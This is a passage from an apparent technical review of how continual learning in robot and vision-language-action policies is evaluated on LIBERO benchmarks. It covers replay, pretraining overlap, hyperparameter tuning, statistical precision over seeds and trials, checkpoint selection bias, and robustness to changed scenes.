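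| Policy | Parameters | Success, 100 samples | NBT, 10 samples | NBT, 100 samples | NBT, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 3 billion | 0.838 | 0.583 | 0.117 | 0.001 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 0.941 | 0.747 | 0.184 | 0.016 |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | 26 million | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.520 | 0.102 |
| BC-Transformer | 15 million | 0.675 | 0.710 | 0.463 | 0.262 |
| BC-ViT | 15 million | 0.609 | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.189 |

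With only ten samples stored per task, about a tenth of one demonstration, every policy forgot most of what it had learned. The problem is too little variety, not too little repetition. Half of every training batch comes from the store whatever its size, so in the last stage π0 trains on each of the 90 stored samples more than 400 times. With 100 samples per task, the VLA models lost 14% to 20% of their success and the small policies lost 68% to 81%.

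Pretraining alone may not explain this difference, because the VLA models also have over 100 times as many parameters and different architectures and training schedules. The researchers therefore trained three versions of π0 with the same architecture and 1,000 stored samples per task. One had the full pretraining, one started from a model pretrained on images and text but no robot data, and one started from scratch.

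| Policy | Success | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| π0, pretrained on images, text and robot data | 0.863 | −0.032 |
| π0, pretrained on images and text only | 0.899 | 0.016 |
| π0 from scratch | 0.655 | −0.039 |
| BC-Transformer | 0.678 | 0.191 |

With this much replay, pretraining made π0 much better at learning tasks but did not reduce forgetting, since the version trained from scratch forgot nothing either. Low success alone doesn't explain why that version forgot nothing, because BC-Transformer had about the same success and still lost 0.19. The difference between those two must come from size, architecture or the way they were trained.

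Pretraining matters more when fewer samples are stored. The gap in forgetting between the versions of π0 with and without pretraining widened as the number of stored samples fell. On LIBERO-Object with ten samples, the version pretrained on robot data forgot less than the other two. These results probably understate the benefit of pretraining, because if a policy without it has a low success rate, that rate cannot drop as far.

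Model size seems to have a separate effect. In smaller versions of π0 trained from scratch, NBT fell from 0.110 with about 18 million parameters to −0.052 with about 650 million. However, the smallest version also used a different type of image encoder. The table also lists no success rates, so a low NBT could again mean that a policy had learned little. Changing the training objective while keeping the architecture had almost no effect.

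Hu and colleagues suggest that large models might forget less because a network with billions of weights can change in many directions without disturbing an old skill. They estimated how strongly each weight affected performance on the pretraining tasks, then averaged these values, counting most heavily the weights that the new task was pushing hardest. The average was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small policy, which suggests less interference in the large model. But they scaled each model's values by its own largest value, so a few extremely important weights in the large model could also produce a low average.

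### Had the policy already seen the tasks?

A pretrained policy may have been trained on the test tasks before the sequence starts. The replay study doesn't state whether the robot data used to pretrain its models included LIBERO. If it did, the "new" tasks were not entirely new, and the high success rates and quick recovery of lost skills would be less surprising.

One version of π0 was pretrained only on images and text, without robot demonstrations. With 1,000 stored samples per task, it learned the tasks at least as well as the fully pretrained version and forgot almost as little, so overlap in robot data can't be the main reason for the low forgetting with a large store. Overlap could still explain some of the advantage with ten samples per task, where the robot data did make a difference.

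Hu and colleagues' experiments overlap by design, to some extent, because the starting policy had trained on demonstrations from the same suite. They don't specify which of the suite's tasks these demonstrations covered. On LIBERO-Long, where they used 432 demonstrations, the starting policy succeeded in 83.0% of trials on the training tasks and 83.4% on the held-out tasks. The suite's tasks are long and varied, so the policy had probably trained on the held-out ones too. If so, the "zero-shot" score for this suite measures retention of trained skills rather than success on new tasks. On LIBERO-Object, with ten demonstrations, the policy started at 55.6% on the training tasks and only 19.6% on the held-out ones, which looks more like a real difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

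Pretraining data can overlap with a benchmark to different degrees. A policy pretrained on the benchmark's own demonstrations has already practised the test tasks. If it was pretrained on other tasks in the same simulated kitchen, it has experience with the objects and the robot but not with the test tasks themselves. LIBERO's pretraining set, LIBERO-90, provides this second kind of experience, and using it is legitimate as long as researchers disclose it.

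A paper can clear up most of the uncertainty in a few lines. It should list the pretraining datasets and state whether they contain the benchmark's demonstrations, tasks or scenes. If the researchers prepared the policy with further demonstrations, they should report how many they used for each task, including the held-out ones. They should also test the policy on all the tasks before the sequence begins, which adds one row to the results matrix. When a company hasn't published its pretraining data, newly designed tasks are safer than a benchmark that has been public for years.

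Starting every method from the same pretrained weights removes one source of unfairness, since they all benefit from the same overlap. The ranking may therefore still be useful even if the amount of forgetting is misleading.

### Choosing settings with hindsight

Every learning algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of EWC's penalty. Researchers usually run the whole task sequence with many settings and report the results for the best one, but a robot at work can't repeat the sequence to find better settings.

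*Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021), a survey, notes that many studies choose settings this way even when the classifier is supposed to see its data only once. Their results may therefore be better than anyone could achieve in practice.

*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting each trial of a setting to k percent of the agent's lifetime. Researchers pick the best setting from these short runs, fix it, and then train new agents for the full lifetime. With a lifetime of ten million steps and k = 1, each trial lasts 100,000 steps.

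They tested two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN and SAC, in four environments:

| Environment | Algorithm | Lifetime in steps | Tuning window | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching falling objects | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | Two parts of the observation swap places every 10,000 steps |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Collecting items in an endless grid | DQN | 1.5 million | 300,000 | Some rewards switch every 150,000 steps |
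| Simulated four-legged robot | SAC | 1 million | 10,000, after 10,000 random steps | Walking becomes running halfway through |

In all four, the agents with briefly tuned settings did poorly over their lifetimes. In the catching and balancing tasks, performance collapsed after the tuning window, whichever of three criteria the researchers used to pick the best settings. The four-legged robot learned to walk faster than with the default settings, but then learned almost nothing about running. Agents did poorly even in the pole task, where nothing changes, so unexpected tasks aren't the only problem.

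Tuning on a short part of the lifetime favors fast learning and reveals little about stability. In the catching task, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. When Mesbahi and colleagues increased k, the percentage of the lifetime used for tuning, in steps from 1 to 100, lifetime performance improved in the catching and balancing tasks.

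They also added techniques that help keep networks able to learn, such as a penalty on weights that move far from their initial values. Most of these helped, but none was best in every task. That penalty worked best in the grid world but worsened the four-legged robot's performance. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, was the most reliable technique in the pole task but failed in the grid world.

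*Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that all the algorithms succeeded equally when tuned over the whole lifetime. With limited tuning, recent continual learning algorithms beat the standard ones. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide the difference that a study of continual learning is meant to find.

One objection to the proposal is that k is arbitrary. Mesbahi and colleagues accept that the choice depends on the experimenter's goals, and suggest a window long enough to include some of the changes but not all of them. In a sequence of ten equally long robot tasks, k = 10 would cover only the first task. The policy would have nothing to forget yet, so the test couldn't help choose an EWC penalty or the size of a replay store. The window would have to cover at least two tasks (k = 20), and those two might still be unlike the other eight.

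Another difficulty is the number of steps that tuning can take. Trying several values of k is demanding, as Mesbahi and colleagues acknowledge, and even a single small value can be, because k limits the length of each trial run and not the number of runs. Their list of options for DQN in the catching task allows 960 combinations. With ten runs of 100,000 steps for each, a full search takes 960 million steps, or 96 lifetimes. Nobody could do that on a deployed robot, so a stricter rule would limit the total number of steps across all trial runs.

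One could also object that the rule is too strict, since engineers can tune a robot in a simulator or on other tasks before they deliver it. Cha and Cho (2024) base their alternative in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* on this idea, choosing settings on one dataset and testing them on another with the same number of tasks and classes. For each image classification method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings with five class orders each, then ran the best combination on the second dataset.

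On the first dataset, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their original papers had reported. On the second, most of the leading methods fell short of their reported performance, especially the most recent ones. The study included more than 8,000 experiments, all on image classification, but robotics researchers could easily adopt the same procedure. For example, they could choose all settings on LIBERO-Spatial and then test on LIBERO-Goal without changing them.

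Tuning on a separate sequence is realistic if engineers know roughly what kind of tasks the robot will meet. The k-percent rule is closer to the case where they can observe the robot at work for a week but can't adjust it after that.

### Equal effort for old and new methods

Researchers usually know their own method best and have the strongest reason to tune it carefully. The baseline may use settings from an old paper or have none chosen specifically for it. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) showed that simple training outperformed considerably more complex continual learning algorithms when it used a carefully chosen learning rate schedule and batch size, along with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

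Hu and colleagues didn't tune sequential fine-tuning, but for rivals such as EWC and replay they searched within a factor of ten of the values in the original papers. This makes the success of sequential fine-tuning more convincing. However, all the methods shared a learning rate, batch size and LoRA size taken from an existing configuration for reinforcement learning of VLA models. Those defaults probably suited sequential fine-tuning, which adds nothing to the basic algorithm. EWC might have needed a different learning rate, or a penalty outside the searched range, since its original values came from much smaller networks.

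The replay study's list of training settings doesn't include the strength of the EWC penalty. EWC is the same as sequential fine-tuning when the strength is zero, and the policy hardly changes when it is very large. A single result at an unreported strength therefore shows little about what EWC could achieve on a VLA model.

A method with six settings needs a larger search than a method with two, so giving each method one search does not make tuning effort equal. The best of many results is also partly luck. Suppose 20 combinations of settings are equally good, but final success varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the 20 will look about 5.6 points better than average. Rerunning the chosen combination with new random seeds removes this advantage. Papers should also report how many combinations they tried for each method, which data they used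 to choose between them, and how each method performs with its default settings.

### What each baseline can establish

Sequential fine-tuning shows how much a policy forgets without protection, and so whether it needs protection on a given benchmark. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, sequential fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting, so avoiding forgetting there isn't evidence that another method's protection works. It isn't a reliable lower bound either, since it beat EWC by 15 points on LIBERO-Spatial. A useful comparison gives it the same starting weights, training signal and trainable layers as the new method. If a new method with LoRA and reinforcement learning beat sequential fine-tuning on demonstrations, that would mostly confirm that the training signal matters.

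Evaluations of a pretrained policy also need the unchanged starting policy as a baseline. RETAIN's final success rate on LIBERO-Long was 86.2%, but the policy started at 83.0%, so the gain was only 3.2 percentage points.

The single-task baseline shows what the model can learn from one task with the available data and training time. If a policy reaches 60% on a task in the sequence and 62% when trained on that task alone, better protection against forgetting won't help much. Hu and colleagues don't name a single-task baseline, but their method with separate LoRA weights for each task amounts to one, because each set of weights starts from the original model and trains on a single task. Sequential fine-tuning ended only 0.8 to 1.6 points above this baseline on the three suites. Sharing weights across tasks therefore saved storage without lowering success, but earlier tasks contributed little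 to final success on later ones.

Multitask training would be an upper limit only if it always found the best policy for all the tasks together. Conflicts between tasks, unequal reward scales or too little training can prevent this. In Continual World, PackNet beat multitask training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, multitask training beat sequential fine-tuning by 0.7 to 4.6 points on the practised tasks of all three suites, but on the held-out tasks of LIBERO-Spatial it scored 51.2% and sequential fine-tuning scored 57.1%.

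They then took the three cases where multitask training had its largest lead and doubled the number of attempts on the task with the lowest success, and sequential fine-tuning caught up. The lead therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit on learning in sequence. But the comparison was no longer equal, because doubling the attempts on one task in a five-task sequence adds a fifth to the total, and they report no matching extension for multitask training. Choosing the weakest task also takes hindsight if it can't be identified until the end of the sequence.

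A multitask score is easier to interpret if researchers report two versions. One should use the same total amount of training as the sequence, and the other should train until success stops rising. If a continual learner beats the first version but not the second, the multitask policy needed more training. If it beats both, learning the tasks in order may have helped, provided that researchers tuned the multitask policy separately.

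## How many trials, seeds and task orders does a reliable comparison need?

Two methods with the same pretraining, training signal and tuning can still get different scores by chance. Scores vary between trials and also between training runs, because each run uses its own random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Scores also depend on which tasks the experimenter picked and the order of those tasks. Measuring the variation from one of these sources gives little information about the others.

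### What 20 trials can show

If a policy's true success rate is p, the rate measured in n independent trials has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If a policy succeeds with probability p, its success rate measured over n independent trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.80 and 20 trials, the standard error is 0.089. Forgetting is the difference between the success rates measured before and after the policy learns later tasks, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.126. A policy that has forgotten nothing will therefore often appear to have lost or gained ten percentage points or more.

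NBT is less noisy because it averages many cells of the results matrix. The table gives the standard errors from trials alone, for a ten-task sequence in which every true success rate is 0.80.

| Trials per cell | One success rate | One drop | NBT over nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.022 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.007 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an NBT of 0.02 from one run with 20 trials per cell is compatible with true values from about −0.05 to 0.09. This rules out severe forgetting but doesn't establish that there was none. The uncertainty is much larger for a single task, where a measured drop of zero could occur even with a real loss of almost 0.25.

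The formula fails for perfect scores because it gives a standard error of zero, even though a policy with a true success rate of 0.86 has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of 20 trials.

### Why more trials can't replace more training runs

*NS-VLA* (2026) reports large differences between seeds in ordinary training, without a task sequence. One of its baselines, VLA-Adapter, was trained on five demonstrations per task with three seeds. The three resulting models scored 0.0%, 42.5% and 45.5% on LIBERO-Long, with 200 trials per seed. More trials of the first model would only have confirmed that it fails. Running only the other two seeds would have given an average of 44%, compared with 29% for all three.

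Suppose the true success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of σ. With S runs and n trials of each, the standard error of the average is approximately

√(σ² / S + p(1 − p) / (S × n)).

More trials shrink only the second term. If σ is 0.05 and p is 0.80, the same 500 trials give very different precision depending on how many runs they cover:

| Training runs | Trials per run | Standard error |
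|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.020 |

Even with unlimited trials, a single run would have a standard error of 0.050. In continual learning, a run is one pass through the whole task sequence. Its ten tasks don't count as ten runs, because a bad first stage can affect everything after it.

Variation between runs can be far larger than 0.05. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (the replay study), the small policy BC-ViT averaged 0.543 on LIBERO-Object with 1,000 stored samples per task, with a standard deviation of 0.268 across seeds. Even with only 20 trials per task, trial noise alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.035. GR00T's standard deviation across seeds on the same suite was 0.004.

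On LIBERO-Object, GR00T had an NBT of 0.019 and the small diffusion policy 0.025, but the latter had a standard deviation of 0.056, so there is no evidence that either forgot less. With 100 stored samples, GR00T scored 0.117 (standard deviation 0.044) and the diffusion policy 0.430 (standard deviation 0.080), a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

Results for the same setting can also differ within a paper. The replay study's main table gives π0 an NBT of −0.005 on LIBERO-Goal, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Its comparison of pretraining levels gives −0.097 for what looks like the same model with the same amount of stored data. Kim and colleagues list final success rates of 0.961 and 0.925 for their method on one assembly sequence, apparently with identical settings. In their ablation study, resetting the critic at each stage lowered the rate from 0.961 to 0.942, and training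 the critic on old data as well lowered it to 0.925. Neither drop is larger than the difference between the two results for the unmodified method.

Researchers can rarely do several training runs on a physical robot. In Kim and colleagues' two task sequences on a real arm, the trained policies succeeded in 252 of 260 trials on earlier tasks, or 97%. That estimates the success rate of those policies precisely, with a standard error of about one percentage point. But the 260 trials apparently come from one training run of each sequence, so we can't tell from them how often the method would produce policies this good.

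### The best of ten checkpoints

Many experimenters save several versions of the policy (checkpoints) during a stage, test each one and keep the best. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.80 and each gets 20 independent trials. The best of the ten is expected to score about 0.93 by chance. If that score goes into the results matrix, the policy will score about 0.13 lower on average when it is tested again after the next stage, even though it has forgotten nothing.

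The expected false drop is still 0.08 with 50 trials per checkpoint and about 0.03 with 500. More training runs don't reduce it, because the error has the same direction in every run. It may also distort rankings, because a method that learns quickly has more checkpoints near its peak, and so more chances of a lucky score, than one that peaks only at the end of the stage.

Kim and colleagues' simulated results have this problem because the paper measures forgetting against the highest success rate from all the tests in a stage. Part of their method's NBT of 0.065 could therefore be an artefact. They also tested a version that keeps a separate learner for each task. Its NBT would have indicated the size of the bias, but they left it blank in their table.

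Liu and colleagues also test 11 checkpoints from each stage, with 20 trials each, and keep the best. They don't describe retesting the chosen checkpoint on the current task to replace its winning score. If that score is the reference for NBT, their results have the same bias. The bias would be smaller than in the example, because early checkpoints are usually worse than late ones and are unlikely to be chosen.

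PackNet's results fit this suspicion. Its frozen weights should prevent forgetting, yet its NBT was between 0.06 and 0.17 on the four suites with Liu and colleagues' ResNet-and-transformer policy. Selection could explain much of that. Pruning could also explain some of it, because Liu and colleagues calculated PackNet's scores before the fine-tuning that follows pruning.

The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again, from starting positions that were not used to choose it, and put only the second score in the matrix. For ten LIBERO tasks, testing the checkpoints takes 2,200 trials and the later tests of old tasks take 900. Another 20 trials for each chosen checkpoint would add 200, or about 6%.

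Training for a fixed number of steps and keeping the last checkpoint avoids the bias. The replay study trained its policies this way, so selection can't have distorted its NBT scores. But the last checkpoint isn't always a good one, particularly in reinforcement learning, where performance can rise and fall throughout training. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that on single tasks, both common choices, the last policy and the best of those tested periodically, could fall well short of the best policy that training had produced. They recommend choosing the policy by a separate validation test, with a limit on how much computation it can use.

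### Task order and the choice of tasks

Liu and colleagues ran experience replay and PackNet in five task orders. Both methods' performance varied with the order, and the variation was statistically significant for PackNet. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with three assembly tasks, experience replay had an NBT of 0.339 in one order but averaged 0.518 over four. Their own method forgot far less than replay both in that order and on average, so the order changed the amount of forgetting but not the ranking of the two methods.

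Other results depended less on order. Hu and colleagues trained their VLA model on the five LIBERO-Spatial tasks in four orders. Final success ranged from 79.8% to 81.2% and NBT from −0.3 to 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Forward transfer varied more, from 0.8 to 3.9 points. They reordered the tasks only for sequential fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether EWC or replay would have done better in another order. Wołczyk and colleagues report that using another order for the Continual World tasks didn't change their findings.

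In a comparison of methods, the ranking matters more than the scores. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026), a study of motion forecasting, therefore examines how much of an observed ranking holds when the task order changes. Robotics researchers could check this by running every method in every order they test.

Order effects arise partly from the distance between related tasks. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) describes a classification experiment with two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones. Forgetting of the first similar task increased as the second was placed later in the sequence. The experiment didn't involve robots, but a robot that learns to open a drawer might likewise retain that skill better if it learns to open a cupboard next than if it learns five unrelated tasks in between.

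Some studies of task order also change the tasks. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) compared three ways of dividing 100 image classes into ten tasks. The method Learning without Forgetting forgot significantly more when each task contained similar classes. But regrouping the classes creates ten new tasks, so the result reflects the choice of tasks as much as their order.

The first of Kim and colleagues' two simulated benchmarks reorders the same three tasks, which isolates the effect of order. The second has four sequences of five tasks, with 20 different parts to assemble, so order and tasks change together. Its results can't separate the two effects, but they give a better idea of how the method would do on untested parts. Running LIBERO-Spatial with 100 seeds wouldn't show how a method would do on untested tasks, because the ten tasks would always be the same.

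Ten tasks have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers can only sample them. Random samples can be unbalanced. In Kim and colleagues' four orders, inserting the peg never comes last, so forgetting on that task counts in all four NBT scores, while forgetting on threading the nut and on meshing the gear each counts in only two. Rotating the sequence prevents this imbalance. With three tasks, the orders 1–2–3, 2–3–1 and 3–1–2 put every task in every position once, although most tasks keep the same neighbours.

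Researchers shouldn't report only the task order that works best. Finding that order requires data from all the tasks in advance, as *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) points out, and a household robot has to learn tasks in whatever order its owner requests them.

### How much repetition do studies report?

A dash in the table means the paper's main description of the setup doesn't give the number. *Beyond Expert Replay* (2026) tests an addition to experience replay for VLA models.

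| Study | Training runs per setting | Trials per task and test | Task sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wołczyk and colleagues | Usually 20 | – | One main order, one alternative |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | 20 | One order per suite, plus a test of five orders |
| Replay study | – | – | One order per suite |
| Hu and colleagues | 3 | – | One order per suite, three more for LIBERO-Spatial |
| Kim and colleagues, simulation | 4 | – | Four orders of three tasks, four sequences of five tasks |
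| Kim and colleagues, real arm | Apparently 1 | 20 | One of three tasks, one of five |
| *Beyond Expert Replay* | 1 | 50 | Ten tasks from each of three suites |

The number of runs has fallen since 2021, probably because the models have grown. In simulation, trials take less compute than training, which may be why *Beyond Expert Replay* has many trials but only one seed. Its final averages are taken over 500 trials per suite, so trial noise alone gives the difference between two methods a standard error of about 0.025. But with one seed, we can't estimate how much that difference would change if the methods were trained again with a different seed.

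Three runs are better, but they give only a rough estimate of the variation, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two when there are many runs. Hu and colleagues report an NBT of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.5 for sequential fine-tuning on LIBERO-Spatial, which gives an interval from about −1.9 to 2.5 percentage points. This still supports their main claim, because the version trained on demonstrations lost 79 points, far more than the top of that interval.

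The ranking of methods is less certain. On LIBERO-Spatial, sequential fine-tuning clearly beat EWC, by 15.1 points with a standard error of about 1.0. Its lead over replay was only 1.0 point, with a standard error of 0.6, and could easily be due to chance.

### Intervals and paired comparisons

Wołczyk and colleagues calculate their intervals with the bootstrap, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. Given 20 runs, a program draws 20 of their scores at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If several tasks or orders contribute to the score, the program should draw separately within each one, so that every sample has the same mix of tasks and orders as the experiment.

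The bootstrap has to resample whole training runs. Resampling individual trials would treat 500 trials of one policy as 500 independent pieces of evidence about the method, making the interval far too narrow. The bootstrap also can't make up for a very small sample. For VLA-Adapter's three scores, it gives an interval from 0.0% to 45.5%, which are just the lowest and highest scores.

Pairing can make a small number of runs more informative. Both methods use the same seeds, task orders and starting positions, and the analysis looks at the difference within each pair. Suppose two methods get these final success rates in five task orders:

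| Order | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

If we ignore the pairs, the average difference of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.047 and looks like noise. If we compare within pairs, the standard error is 0.004, because hard orders are hard for both methods and that variation cancels out. Pairing helps only if the methods respond similarly to the conditions they share. Sharing a task order probably helps more than sharing a seed, since two different algorithms may use the same random numbers in unrelated ways.

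*What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), a study of VLA pretraining, is unusually careful in comparing its two training pipelines. It uses the same three seeds for both, counts seeds rather than trials as repetitions, and reports the difference between the pipelines for each seed. It omits a significance test because three seeds can't support strong conclusions.

Trials can be paired too. For one set of simulated tasks, Hu and colleagues limited the starting states to 40 object positions and four rotations, and tested every method on the same ones. Suppose methods A and B face the same 50 starting positions. Both succeed from 38, both fail from six, only A succeeds from five, and only B succeeds from one. A succeeds 86% of the time and B 78%, but their results differ at only six positions. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still happen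 about 22% of the time.

Fixed starting positions also limit the value of extra trials. LIBERO has 50 official starting positions for testing each task, so 500 trials on one task would repeat each position ten times. If the policy always acts the same way in the same situation, the repeats add no information.

### When to stop testing a real robot

An experimenter needs about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 0.80 and 0.90. At three minutes per trial, testing both policies on one task takes 20 hours. If the true rates were 0.20 and 0.90, a handful of trials would be enough, but nobody knows the true rates beforehand.

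Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as the difference is significant produces too many false positives. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, checking five times at equal intervals raises the chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good policies to about 14%.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks because they set stricter thresholds along the way. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces one for robots, called STEP. The experimenter chooses an acceptable false positive rate and tests the two policies in pairs of trials. Policies that are harder to tell apart need more trials, and the paper describes the number required as close to the minimum possible. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to scores other than success or failure, so a laboratory could use partial credit and still control false positives.

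The same approach could work for forgetting. The experimenter would save the policy that had just learned the bowl task and, after the button stage, alternate trials of the saved policy and the current one on the bowl task. Alternating would keep a change in lighting or a worn gripper from looking like forgetting. Since the saved policy gets new trials, a lucky score at the end of its stage would not affect the comparison. But stopping a test early tends to exaggerate the measured difference, so the success rates should come with intervals that allow for the stopping rule.

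A sequential test controls only errors from trial-to-trial variation. It can show that one trained policy is better than another, but not that the method behind it is better. Suppose a laboratory has 400 trials for comparing two methods, both with true success rates around 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05 between training runs. If it trains each method once and runs 200 trials per policy, the measured difference in success rate has a standard error of 0.081. Training each method four times and running 50 trials per policy reduces the standard error to 0.053.

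## Do good benchmark scores carry over to changed conditions and real robots?

More trials and training runs make a success rate more precise, but it still applies only to the conditions tested. In LIBERO, those conditions are nearly the same as in the training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that each test has the same instruction, objects, background and success criterion as the demonstrations. Only the objects' starting positions vary, by amounts too small to see. A policy could therefore do well by repeating memorised movements, and a low forgetting score might show only that it still remembers them.

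### Changing a familiar scene

Zhou and colleagues looked for memorised movements in a policy whose task was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they swapped the bottle for alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, it reached for where the bottle had been and closed its gripper. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it moved almost exactly as before.

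The researchers also moved the objects. OpenVLA, an older VLA model, and π0 never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5, the successor to π0, still had some success up to about 0.4. The researchers conclude that LIBERO scores above 90% largely reflect rote memorisation. The results with displaced objects are good evidence for this, because a policy that located objects in the image would at least have reached towards them. The results with nonsense instructions are weaker evidence, because if a scene appears with only one task in training, a policy can identify the task from the image alone and ignore the instruction without performing worse.

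*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates (%) for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Position of the outside camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 |
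| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 |

The wrist camera helped a lot when the outside camera moved, but not when the arm started in a different pose. Fei and colleagues say varied training made π0 more robust, but it dropped 87.6 points when the starting pose changed, the largest such drop among the ten models.

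Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, apparently because the models made little use of them. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to fetch the original object. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with a blank instruction as with the real one. The paper reports a significant drop from blank instructions only on the suite of long tasks. This is puzzling because all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so a blank instruction should have lowered success there too, unless small differences in the starting positions were enough to identify the task.

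Models have since become more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a model that predicts both scene changes and actions scored 98.2% on the original LIBERO tasks and 87.8% over all the LIBERO-Plus conditions. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another model scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on 10,030 altered versions of its tasks, without extra training. Neither model learned the tasks in sequence, so these scores don't show whether robustness survives continual learning.

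### Forgetting that the standard test misses

In November 2026, Ruiz and colleagues tested whether good benchmark scores carry over to changed conditions. They repeated the π0 experiment from *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (the replay study), which had found almost no forgetting with 1,000 stored samples per task. They trained the policy only on the standard scenes, and after each stage they tested it on every task so far, in both the standard scenes and the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The table averages the results for changed conditions over the seven kinds of change.

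| Suite | Standard: success when learned | Standard: NBT | Changed: success when learned | Changed: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.026 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.005 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.017 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.036 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Under changed conditions, the policy's initial success was 0.25 to 0.38 lower, and it then lost most of that success, often after learning only one or two more tasks. LIBERO-10's NBT of 0.16 is low only because the policy had so little initial success to lose. After a rough correction for the last task, which counts as zero in these scores, the policy lost about five sixths of its initial success under these conditions on Spatial and Object, and nearly all of it on Goal and LIBERO-10.

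The kind of change affected how well the policy did at first. Lighting changes usually reduced success the least, while with a new starting pose success was between 0.21 and 0.26 on every suite. The kind of change had much less effect on which tasks kept some success. On Spatial and Object, these were largely the same tasks at the same stages, whatever had changed in the scene (average correlations of 0.73 and 0.82). Ruiz and colleagues therefore suspect a common cause inside the model.

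The policy may default to its most recent task when a scene looks unfamiliar. Half of every training batch comes from the current task, and up to nine old tasks share the other half. Such a policy would do fairly well on a task right after learning it and fail soon afterwards, both when the camera had changed and when the lighting had. Recordings of failed trials could test this by showing whether the arm carries out the latest task instead of the requested one.

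The researchers also fitted linear probes, simple formulas that predict the position of the gripper or the object from the model's internal activity. Probes fitted on standard scenes worked well there but badly in altered scenes, often worse than always guessing the average position. Probes fitted on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy. The model therefore still seems to encode the positions in altered scenes, but differently than in standard ones.

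This doesn't explain the forgetting by itself. For the gripper, the probe carried over from standard scenes was the worst of the three in 96.6% of the cells. Cells for newly learned tasks make up 18% of the matrix, so most of them must show the same mismatch, even though the policy still had some success right after learning. Encoding an object's position also doesn't guarantee that the policy can act on it correctly. A second analysis compared the model's internal activity for each task right after learning and at the end of the sequence. In altered scenes, activity in the image encoder had changed only slightly more than in standard scenes. Activity in the part that produces actions had changed the most, though the results for that part were noisy.

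The study covers one model, one replay method and one training run. Some scores come from only four to ten scenes, but these are nearly all for lighting and background tests, so they can't explain a collapse under all seven kinds of change. More importantly, the study has no multitask baseline. In Fei and colleagues' tests, a π0 model that hadn't learned the tasks in sequence averaged 56% over the seven kinds of change. That suggests training in sequence caused much of the collapse, but the two groups trained their models differently.

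Hu and colleagues changed the camera and lighting from task to task and still found little forgetting. But their policy had trained under those conditions, while Ruiz and colleagues tested under conditions that never appeared in training. Hu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations. An obvious next experiment would vary the cameras and lighting in the stored samples and test whether replay then preserves robustness too.

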